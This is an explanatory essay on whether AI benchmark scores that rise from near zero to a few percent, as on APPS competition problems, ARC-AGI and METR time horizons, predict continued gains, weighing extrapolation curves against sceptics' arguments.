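# Extrapolating AI benchmark progress from very low scores: does a rise from near zero to a few percent on competition problems imply steady gains?

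## What a solve rate of a few percent measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Many of the harder benchmarks use problems from mathematics and programming contests, or similar problems, because a computer can check the answers. When such a benchmark is new, the best systems may solve almost none of it. Once a system solves two or three percent, people who follow the field have to decide how much to infer from that.

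APPS, a programming benchmark from 2021, includes competition problems. In May of that year its makers tested four language models on 1,000 of them, and no model solved any. By the summer of 2022, researchers were publishing scores of about 2%, 8% or 18%, depending on how they counted. Someone who saw those figures at the time might have expected steady gains to follow, or might have doubted that much had changed, since the same models could look hopeless or promising under different counting rules.

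### How the scores work

The solve rate is the share of a benchmark's problems that a system solves, so solving 30 problems out of 1,000 gives a rate of 3%. Programming problems are usually scored by strict accuracy, which counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test case. A program that passes 20 of 21 tests gets no credit. The best published score is the highest score any system had reached by a given date. For the APPS competition problems, it was 0.00% in May 2021.

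A solve rate also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Pass@1 is the chance that it solves a problem in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gives an example problem on which a single program from the model passes with probability 0.005, so pass@1 is 0.5%. With 100 independent attempts, the same model has a 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, chance of passing at least once. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is above 99%.

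To estimate pass@k for a whole benchmark, Chen and colleagues generate n programs per problem, count the c programs that pass, and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n include at least one correct one. They then average over all problems. Averages of this kind can land on odd values: a score of 0.02% on 1,000 problems means a fifth of a problem, which only makes sense as a mean over many tries.

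Three more terms are common in arguments about low scores. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a system's training data. Codex, for example, learned from public code on GitHub, and Chen and colleagues point out that more than ten public repositories there contain solutions to problems from Codeforces, a contest site that supplied some of the problems in APPS. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple harness might generate 1,000 programs, run them on the sample inputs in the problem statement, and submit one that works. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so near a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. According to its results page, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), Vals AI has stopped running that contest-programming benchmark on new models for this reason.

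### What is in APPS

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from sites where programmers share them, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. They wrote a separate parser for each site and removed duplicates and problems that depend on pictures. Students then spent six months cleaning up the dataset. It includes 131,836 test cases and 232,444 solutions written by people. Half of the problems are for training and half are for testing.

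Each site had its own difficulty scale, so the team mapped them all onto three levels. A programmer with a year or two of experience can usually solve introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string. Interview problems require more algorithmic thought and often involve trees or graphs. Competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The test half contains 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems.

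A model reads the problem statement, which averages about 293 words, and writes a Python program. The test software runs the program on a list of inputs, about 21 per problem, and compares its outputs with the right ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reported strict accuracy and a softer measure, the average share of test cases passed. They fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, on the training half. It passed 6.54% of the test cases on competition problems but solved none of the problems. It still solved none with five tries at each.

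So a model can score zero under strict accuracy even if its programs pass some tests, and the team worried that the strict rule might hide real improvement. As an illustration, a program with a 90% chance of passing each of 21 tests would pass them all only 11% of the time if the tests were independent, which they aren't. But a program that always prints the same answer will pass a few tests by luck, so 6.54% is weak evidence of skill. Chen and colleagues dropped the partial-credit measure and kept the strict one.

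### From zero to a few percent

Several papers added results to the competition-level series over the next year. Chen and colleagues tested Codex in July 2021. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) tested a small version of DeepMind's contest-programming system. *CodeRL* (2022) trained a small model with reinforcement learning, using test results as the reward, and also ran older models with 1,000 attempts. *CodeT* (2022) tested a later Codex model, code-davinci-002, without any training on APPS.

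| Date | System | Attempts allowed per problem | Competition-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 1 | 0.00% |
| May 2021 | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 5 | 0.00% |
| July 2021 | Codex 12B | 1 | 0.02% |
| July 2021 | Codex 12B | 100 | 1.05% |
| July 2021 | Codex 12B | 1,000 | 3.23% |
| July 2021 | Codex 12B | 1, picked from 1,000 | 3.04% |
| Early 2022 | AlphaCode 1B | 5, picked from 1,000 | 4.58% |
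| Early 2022 | AlphaCode 1B | 5, picked from 50,000 | 7.75% |
| July 2022 | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 1,000 | 11.40% |
| July 2022 | GPT-J 6B | 1 | 0.50% |
| July 2022 | GPT-J 6B | 1,000 | 13.51% |
| July 2022 | CodeRL 770M | 1 | 0.75% |
| July 2022 | CodeRL 770M | 1, picked from 1,000 | 4.88% |
| July 2022 | CodeRL 770M | 1,000 | 17.90% |
| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 1 | 1.8% |
| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 50 | 12.1% |

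These figures come from the original papers, which matters because OpenCodePapers, an online leaderboard, seems to have its labels off by one row. It lists Codex at 0.50% with one attempt, which is GPT-J's score, and lists Codex's score of 0.02% under GPT-Neo. The papers themselves differ on AlphaCode's score without filtering, 7.06%. DeepMind's table lists it as a five-attempt result and the CodeRL team's table lists it as a 1,000-attempt result, so the figures above omit it.

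In the GPT-Neo rows, the model's 2021 score of 0.00% was used to represent AI solving none of these problems. A year later the same model scored 11.40% because it was given 1,000 tries per problem. A line drawn between the two scores would show the effect of extra tries, not an improvement in the model.

Most of the rise from GPT-Neo with one attempt (0.00%) to CodeRL with 1,000 (17.90%) comes from extra attempts rather than the better model, but the exact share depends on which change is counted first. Raising the attempts first lifts GPT-Neo to 11.40%, and switching to CodeRL adds the remaining 6.5 points, so attempts account for about 64% of the rise. Switching models first adds 0.75 points, and raising the attempts then accounts for about 96%. The order matters because extra attempts and a better model each increase the other's effect.

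With one attempt per problem, the solve rates are much lower: 0.00%, 0.02%, 0.75% and 1.8%. The last figure is 18 problems out of 1,000, a tenth of the 18% figure. The improvement is still real, and the jump from Codex to code-davinci-002 within a year is large in relative terms.

The 1,000-attempt scores also assume that someone can tell which of the 1,000 programs is right, which nobody can do in a contest. A fairer measure lets the system filter its own programs on the sample tests and submit one. Under this rule, Codex drops only from 3.23% to 3.04%, but CodeRL falls from 17.90% to 4.88%, so nearly three quarters of CodeRL's 1,000-attempt score depends on already knowing which program is right.

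The solve rates in the table also partly reflect training on this type of problem, not just model quality. At 1,000 attempts, GPT-Neo scores 11.40% and Codex 3.23%, although Codex is more than four times larger. This is probably because GPT-Neo was trained on the training half of APPS, while Codex got only a formatting hint in its prompt.

### What became of APPS

Scores kept rising after 2022, but it became harder to tell how many attempts each score reflected. *CodeChain* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 9.46% of the competition problems with filtering, and 15.08% when it also revised its own programs. Both results are labeled pass@1, but for the second, the model wrote 20 programs per problem and then 20 more in each of up to five rounds of revision, so it may have written as many as 120 programs for each one that was scored. OpenCodePapers lists 34.8% for a system built on GPT-4o in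 November 2024, but this figure should be treated with caution because the page contains other errors.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Stanford's general test suite, included the benchmark as one of many scenarios, and a public bet on AI progress from the same year also used it. But running all 5,000 test problems is expensive, so *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) used a random sample of 300, as several groups had done before. Only 60 of those were at competition level. On 60 problems, one extra success raises the score by 1.7 points, about as much as the whole one-attempt gain between May 2021 and July 2022. Scores on such samples therefore can't simply be added to the series in the table.

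*StepCoder* (2024) reworked APPS, partly to improve its quality, into APPS+, a cleaner set for reinforcement learning. DeepMind's researchers had already complained that the APPS tests let too many wrong programs through. *GenX* (2024) also trained on APPS+ and still found far weaker results on interview and competition problems than on introductory ones.

The APPS curve rises from zero to a few percent under one set of rules, but it can't be cleanly extended to the strongest models. Before those models arrived, researchers had begun reporting results on subsets and revised versions of the benchmark, with incompatible attempt counts.

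### Contest programming now

Even in 2022, a low APPS score didn't mean a model would do badly against human contestants. DeepMind entered a much larger version of AlphaCode in simulated runs of ten Codeforces contests, and *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* puts its average rank within the top 54.3% of participants, roughly the middle of the field. It solved mostly the easier problems. A benchmark percentage depends on how hard the problems are, so a score of a few percent doesn't correspond to a fixed level of human skill.

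LiveCodeBench, which draws on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces problems from May 2023 onwards, is the closest thing to a successor. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the Vals AI ranking with 90.52%. Vals AI says models are near-perfect on the easy problems but still struggle on the hard ones. Because the problems and the mix of difficulty are different, the 0.00% of 2021 and the 90.52% of 2026 can't be treated as points on the same curve.

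Live contests provide stronger evidence because the problems are new. At the IOI in 2024, an OpenAI system placed in the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal, and a year later it reached the 98th percentile and won gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI entered the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an event it sponsors, with a model and what one of its researchers called a small harness. The system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Two of the five were problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

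In the newest result, from the 2026 IOI, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports 535.4 points out of 600 for a system that worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The gold threshold was 361.12 and the best human scored 498.27. Scores still depend partly on how many attempts a system makes. On the 2025 problems, further training raised a smaller model in the same project from 130 points to 291, and a loop that generates, tests and refines many programs raised it to 468, a slightly larger gain.

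In contest programming, a rise from zero to a few percent came before mastery, and the full progression took about five years. But this is only one case, and it is easy to pick in hindsight. A reader in 2022, or a reader today looking at another benchmark at 3%, could not use it to predict whether scores will keep rising.

People interpret scores like these in three ways. Some see the first few percent as the start of a rising trend and expect 10 percent, then 20 percent, within years. Sceptics answer that such a small score shows little about what comes next, since it may reflect noise, leaked answers or a few unusually easy problems. Others say the score can't be interpreted without knowing what caused the rise, because a better model and a thousand extra attempts can produce the same percentage.

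## The case for expecting 10 percent and then 20 percent

People who expect the first few percent to grow usually argue from the rate of improvement. In April 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered readers of the online forum LessWrong an even-odds bet that no more than one of seven AI milestones would be reached by the start of 2026. One milestone was solving more than 80% of the APPS competition problems, under strict accuracy and with one attempt per problem.

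When a commenter asked what the best scores on these benchmarks were and how they had changed over time, the one-attempt score on APPS had barely risen above zero. Another commenter thought it would be "a bit weird" if AI had still not made enough progress by 2030, "given the current rate". Even someone who expected AI to miss the 80% mark in 2030 predicted more progress on APPS than on a similar mathematics benchmark, because so much code is available for training.

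Barnett, who conceded the bet in March 2023, came to share this view. He judged that he had predicted nearly all of the milestones poorly. For two of them, a knowledge test called MMLU and the size of training runs, he pointed out that he could have seen the risk by extending the existing trend. On APPS he blamed the benchmark, whose tests accept some wrong programs.

*AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a fuller version of the argument. Epoch AI says forecasters should expect recent growth to continue "unless there is some obvious reason to prevent this". The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI finds no compelling reason for this to stop before 2030. More computing power has so far produced better models, so benchmark scores should keep rising too. Once a task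 shows substantive progress, "performance tends to predictably improve with further scaling". Epoch AI accepts that developers may tune their models to particular tests, but replies that they also did so with older benchmarks, and real abilities still improved as models solved them.

The case for extrapolating depends heavily on what counts as substantive progress. PutnamBench requires formal proofs, which a computer can check, of problems from a university mathematics contest. Epoch AI builds its forecasts on extrapolation, but it declined to extrapolate from the first signs of progress on PutnamBench, which it considered "not enough to be confident in a timeline".

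### Three curves through the same two points

Suppose the best published score on a benchmark goes from 1% to 3% in a year. A forecaster can draw many curves through those two points, and three are common. A straight line adds the same two percentage points every year. An exponential curve triples the score every year. A logistic curve raises the log-odds by the same amount every year. Counting from the date of the 3% score, the curves reach later marks after this many years:

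| Curve | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.5 | 8.5 | 23.5 | 43.5 |
| Yearly tripling | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Logistic | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.1 |

On the straight line, going from 3% to 10% at two points a year takes 3.5 years. If the score triples every year, it takes ln(10/3) / ln 3, or 1.1 years. Tripling can't continue for long, since it would put the score above 100% after 3.2 years. It is also hard to say what would cause the tripling. Exponential growth arises when a quantity grows in proportion to its size, as an investment does, and it isn't obvious why solving 30 problems should make the next 60 easier.

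On a logistic curve, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount each year, where p is the solve rate written as a fraction. The log-odds are −4.60 at 1% and −3.48 at 3%, so the year's gain is 1.12. At that rate, the score would go from 3% to 10% (log-odds of −2.20) in 1.1 years, to 20% (−1.39) in 1.9 years, and to 50% (0) in 3.1 years.

Near zero, this curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Adding 1.12 to the log-odds multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by about 3.06. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the odds and the solve rate are nearly the same number (0.031 and 0.030 at a score of 3%), and the solve rate roughly triples too. In terms of calculus, the curve's growth rate is

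dp/dt = bp − bp²

with b = 1.12 in this example. The first term on its own would give exponential growth. The second term slows it down, but at a score of 3% it is only 3% as large as the first, and at 50% it is half as large. Growth is fastest at 50%, at about 28 points a year, and then slows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the same pattern in other kinds of growth: a curve can look very close to exponential early on while a tiny extra term, for an effect such as overcrowding, later comes to dominate.

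The three curves differ most on the rise from 10% to 20%, which takes five years on the straight line and less than nine months on the logistic curve. Anyone who expects 20% soon after 10% is therefore assuming that the curve bends upward.

Log-odds are also unreliable for scores near zero. A score of 0% has no log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so GPT-Neo's 0.00% on APPS can't be the starting point of a logistic curve. Tiny scores are almost as troublesome. The one-attempt scores of two Codex models, 0.02% in July 2021 and 1.8% a year later, are 4.5 apart in log-odds. Extending that gain would have put APPS above 80% in the autumn of 2023, but *CodeChain* reported no more than about 15% for GPT-3.5 that year. If the first model had scored 0.1%, the same method would have given a date about eight months later, which is too large a shift for a difference of less than one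 problem in 1,000.

### Why scores can stay near zero while systems improve

Strict scoring is one reason to think that a rise from near zero is the visible part of a longer improvement. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, a system has the same chance of getting each step right, and one wrong step ruins the answer. If the system gets each step right 85% of the time, it solves the problem 0.8% of the time (0.85^30). At 90% per step it solves 4.2%, and at 95% it solves 21.5%. Per-step reliability rises by five points each time, but the solve rate rises by about 3 points and then by about 17.

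When per-step reliability is low, even large improvements barely change the solve rate. A system that goes from 50% to 80% reliability per step raises its solve rate from about one in a billion to 0.12%, or roughly one problem on a benchmark of 1,000. Observers would see a flat line at zero and might conclude that the field was stuck. At higher reliability, when the error rate halves, the new solve rate is roughly the square root of the old one. Halving errors from 10% to 5% per step raises the score from 4.2% to 21.5%, and halving them again raises it to 47%.

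Strict accuracy on APPS is all-or-nothing in the same way, which is how GPT-Neo could pass some of the tests and still score zero.

A similar idea was central to a debate about "emergent" abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly show. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, an all-or-nothing rule gives no credit unless every digit is right. A measure that gives partial credit can rise smoothly over the same range of models.

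This supports the extrapolators' picture of steady progress underneath a flat score, but it doesn't tell them when the strict score will start rising quickly, because they still have to convert the smooth measure back into the strict one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites two later papers on this difficulty. Schaeffer and others point out that how well computing power predicts a score depends on the metric. David Owen found benchmark performance moderately predictable overall, but especially hard to forecast before models reach the steep part of the curve, which is the situation for a benchmark at 3%.

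Some jumps may be real, too. A commenter in the 2022 bet thread noted that Google's PaLM model had shown sudden gains on individual tasks, and that an average over many tasks hides them. If scores on different tasks jump at different times, the average can still rise smoothly.

The 30-step calculation is only an illustration. Problems differ in length, and real systems can notice a mistake and go back, so the steps aren't independent. A low score also can't show whether per-step reliability is still rising, since 4.2% is consistent with both a system on its way from 85% to 95% and one stuck at 90%. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs another measurement, such as partial credit or results on easier problems.

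### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, get that extra information from other benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

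A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because some models were tested on several benchmarks, their scores link those benchmarks to each other, and the method can compare models that all score zero on a hard one. For example, the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but easier benchmarks can show that GPT-2 is much more capable.

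The fit doesn't use dates, but when the team plotted the leading models' ability against their release dates, it rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That annual gain is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

This is probably the best evidence for extrapolating, because it gives a reason to use the logistic curve. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that the log-odds on each benchmark rise by a constant 0.55 × α a year, where α is the benchmark's slope. The worked example, from 1% to 3% in a year, corresponds to a slope of about 2. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, the same progress would raise the score from 1% to about 8% in the first year and to 50% soon after the second.

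The team ran one test of how well the trend predicts new models. They fitted the line to models released before September 2024 and compared it with models from the following year. The forecast was fairly accurate, though models improved slightly faster than it predicted. The team chose this cut-off as the hardest case for the forecast because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared then. Every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model. When the team added the sparser data from before 2023, the estimated growth fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast missed by more.

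However, that test was about general ability, and predicting the score on one particular benchmark is harder. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula's predictions accounted for an average of about 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71), even though the formula had been fitted to those same scores.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which the team says isn't true. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A lab that concentrates on contest problems could raise its models' scores on them faster than their general ability, while a lab with other priorities could fall behind on them.

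A less obvious assumption is the shape of the curve near zero. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which the score stays at 0% until ability passes some threshold, then rises in a straight line to 100%. The two versions did about equally well on data held back from the fit, with R² values of 0.868 for the straight-line version and 0.864 for the logistic one. But they give very different forecasts for a benchmark that has risen from 1% to 3% in a year. If ability grows steadily, the score reaches 10% in another 3.5 years under the straight-line version, at two points a year, and in 1.1 years under the logistic one.

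The speed at which other benchmarks have saturated gives some reason to doubt the slower forecast. At two points a year, a benchmark would take about half a century to go from 0% to 100%, but Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. However, the benchmarks that saturated may have had easier problems left to solve.

The estimates are also least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Nearly all scores on these lie on what the team calls the "flat part of the sigmoid", where large differences in ability produce almost no difference in score. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. If so, progress on them will be faster than it forecasts, which again favours the extrapolators. But the wide error bars make it hard to predict when models will reach any given score.

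Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at whether one straight line or something faster better describes progress. The researchers compared eight curves on four measures of ability, including a mathematics index that contained competition problems. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

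On that index and two of the other measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that progress in mathematics and programming may have sped up because a computer can check the answers, which suits them to reinforcement learning. Competition problems can be checked the same way, so there is more reason to trust extrapolation there than in fields where a computer can't easily check the work.

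However, none of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison can show that progress sped up but not whether a curve that flattens would have predicted the data better.

### Whether early data can show where a curve bends

The standard objection to extrapolation is that the early part of an S-shaped curve contains very little information about where the curve will flatten. In the worked example, suppose that current methods can never solve more than 20% of the problems. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 20% passes through 1% and 3%, just as the one with a ceiling of 100% does. A year later, the curve with the low ceiling is at 7.4% and the other is at 8.7%. On a benchmark of 1,000 problems, that is a difference of about 12 problems, which chance alone could produce. The difference becomes hard to miss only after two years, when the curves are at 13% and 22%.

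The same issue led to a public dispute over data from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long human professionals take. On 170 tasks, most of them in software, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Such growth is plausible partly because, on a many-step problem, halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps it has an even chance of completing. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, for example, raises that number from about 14 to 27.

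A solve rate can't go above 100%, so a benchmark score must eventually flatten even if ability keeps rising at the same pace. A time horizon has no such ceiling, so if its trend flattens, the technology must have slowed down. A flattening in METR's time horizon trend would therefore worry someone extrapolating progress more than a benchmark score that slows down at 80%.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a slowdown fits METR's data at least as well as exponential growth does. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, after which growth slows. According to Ge and colleagues, METR had considered such a curve but placed its steepest point far in the future.

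They also offer an explanation, a second model in which a system's overall capability is the product of the quality of its base model and the quality of its reasoning, each following its own S-shaped curve. They prove that when several such curves are multiplied together and take off one after another, the result keeps growing fast until the last curve passes its turning point. A series of separate advances, each of which runs out, can therefore look like one smooth exponential. In their fit, base models passed their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. After that, progress would flatten unless someone found another advance as large as reasoning.

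The explanation is more persuasive than the fit to the data. The simple logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is biased toward the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize the error in the horizons themselves, where the few longest horizons count most. METR chose its curve to minimize the error in the logarithms, where every model counts about equally. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, and both curves were judged on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present their work as an alternative "rather than a definitive rebuttal".

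One of the time-horizon paper's main authors also cautioned in January that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026). The same note reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out. A seven-month doubling time would have produced about 2.4-fold growth, so the latest data then showed no sign of a slowdown.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, defends extrapolation by pointing out that although every exponential eventually flattens, it needn't do so just when somebody analyses it. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends carried on for years. The essay puts the paper by Ge and colleagues at the top of this list because the next model released after their analysis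 was above their curve.

One model above the curve counts against that forecast, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown a year or two later. The list also includes only cases where forecasters expected a slowdown too soon, so it can't show how often such forecasts are right. The essay itself describes how airspeed records rose through several generations of engines and then stalled at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

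For trends whose causes nobody understands well, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. If the current era of AI is dated from 2019, T = 7, so the trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

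For a single benchmark that has climbed from 1% to 3% in a year, the same rule gives much lower odds. The logistic curve needs another 1.1 years to reach 10% and 1.9 years to reach 20%. The chances that the trend lasts that long are about 47% and 35% with T = 1, and would be about 86% and 79% with T = 7. The higher figures apply only if the rise on this benchmark is part of the general improvement in AI models, and not the result of extra attempts or leaked answers.

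## The case that a few percent shows little about what comes next

Sceptics doubt that anyone can tell from the first few percent whether a long rise has begun. Their reasoning appeared in an online forum debate in April 2025, in which both sides looked at the same few scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark, designs its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI.

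The sceptic, who was arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive by 2030, listed seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, each scoring 0.0%, and wrote that a chart of the GPT models would "mostly just be a flat line". Only the newest systems, o1-pro and o3, scored above zero, and both were below 5%. The sceptic didn't see how anyone could draw a trend line from those results that led quickly to AGI.

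One commenter replied that exponential growth looks like a flat line with a late upturn. At their low settings, o1 scored 0.8% and o3 scored 4% about a year later, which is more than two doublings. The commenter called forecasting from so few points "a cursed endeavor" and claimed only that nobody could rule out fast growth.

Other commenters disputed the zeros, since by then the leaderboard had GPT-4.5 at 0.8% and o3-mini at 1.5%. One also pointed out that the puzzles were chosen partly because existing models failed them. This is a real weakness in the flat-line argument, because if a benchmark's makers keep only the problems that current systems can't solve, every older model will score near zero, however much they improved on one another. The sceptic answered that a model able to handle new problems should do well on them whenever the benchmark came out.

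### The easiest problems may fall first

Suppose that 40 problems on a benchmark of 1,000 resemble textbook exercises, and the other 960 need ideas that current systems can't produce. As systems improve, the best published score rises from 0% to 4% and stops. On a second benchmark, the problems are spread evenly from easy to hard, and 4% is followed by 10% and then 20%. The scores on the two benchmarks look the same until they reach 4%.

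A system may also solve its first problems with a method that doesn't work on the rest. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, has said that about half the tasks in the first version were vulnerable to brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of candidate rules until one fits. A system could score well on those tasks without getting closer to solving the others.

How much this matters depends on how hard the hardest problems are. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. Every puzzle is therefore within reach of some ordinary people, whereas some of the competition problems in APPS are too hard for most professional programmers. The sceptics' argument is probably stronger for APPS than for ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark they were debating, although what is hard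 for people isn't always hard for AI.

### Two or three points fit almost any curve

In March 2026, the essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examined four charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who had described AI progress as exponential. One chart showed five scores on GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human experts. An exponential curve fitted the scores very closely, but the essay argues that with only five points, any smooth curve that bends upward would probably fit, including part of a parabola. The fitted curve doubled every 237 days, so despite its close fit to past scores, it would pass 100%, an impossible score, around 21 April, a few weeks after the essay appeared.

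Another of the essay's charts shows scores on Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles. Four models released over several years all scored below 10%, with only slow improvement. Scores then rose sharply within about a month, when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 came out. The essay uses this as evidence against a steady exponential. But the jump also counts against assuming that slow progress will continue, which someone who had seen only the first four scores would have had good reason to predict.

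If three points are too few to support a forecast of rapid growth, the same is true of stagnation, so this argument supports a very wide range of forecasts rather than low ones. The two sides disagree about what to assume when the benchmark's own data provide so little evidence. Extrapolators assume it will follow the trend on other benchmarks, and sceptics reply that nobody knows yet whether it will.

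### Growth from almost nothing looks fast

The sceptic also made fun of growth rates that start from a tiny base. Someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow has doubled their consumption in a day, but nobody expects the doubling to continue. A rise from 0% to 4% is technically infinite growth. On a set of 125 puzzles, a rise from 0.8% to 4% is a fivefold increase, but it means solving only five puzzles instead of one. The sceptic's other example was a joke from *The Economist*, which in 2006 extrapolated the recent trend in blades per razor to 14 by 2010.

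On this view, a growth rate is impressive only if it lasts. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is 41% growth a year. Many things grow faster than that for a while, but very few do so for decades.

This standard is reasonable for a forecast of AGI but too strict for a forecast of one benchmark score. At fivefold growth a year, 4% becomes 20% after one year and 100% after two. No solve rate can grow like that for decades, but a prediction of 20% only requires the trend to last one more year.

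### A score is not the ability it stands for

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became much stronger between 2014 and 2017. Hardly anyone concluded that general intelligence was approaching at the same speed, because the program could only play Go. The sceptic thought nearly all language model benchmarks also measured narrow skills.

Later results give this argument some support. In July 2026, according to ARC Prize's results table, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. Grok 4.5 scored 52.6% and 0.32% respectively. The earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. One way such models failed, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, was by beating a level without learning how the game worked, so the success didn't help them later.

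A score can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled, without retraining, when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its record of a game. The standard test software discarded the oldest messages instead of compressing them.

### Why a doubled score is not a doubled ability

Even under fixed conditions, one percentage point on a benchmark can represent more progress than another. Each point is one hundredth of whatever problems the makers chose, and those problems could be much easier or harder than the next hundredth.

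Suppose an old system solves 2 problems out of 100, and a new one solves the same 2 and 2 more. The score has doubled. Now change the benchmark and leave both systems alone:

| Benchmark | Old system | New system | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 problems | 2% | 4% | Doubled |
| With 100 easy problems added, which both systems solve | 51% | 52% | Up by about a fiftieth |
| Without the 2 problems that both systems solve | 0% | 2% | Infinite |

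The systems differ by two problems in every row. Whether that gain looks like a doubling, a negligible change or a breakthrough depends on the other problems in the set. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove this dependence, since the gain is 0.71 in the first row, 0.04 in the second and undefined in the third.

Scores near either end of the scale can also hide differences between systems. A floor effect occurs when a benchmark is too hard to separate weak systems, so very different ones all score zero. GPT-Neo's 0.00% on APPS was partly a floor effect, since it did pass some test cases. A ceiling effect occurs when a benchmark is too easy to separate strong systems. In ARC Prize's table, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-3 they score 99.95% and 35.00%.

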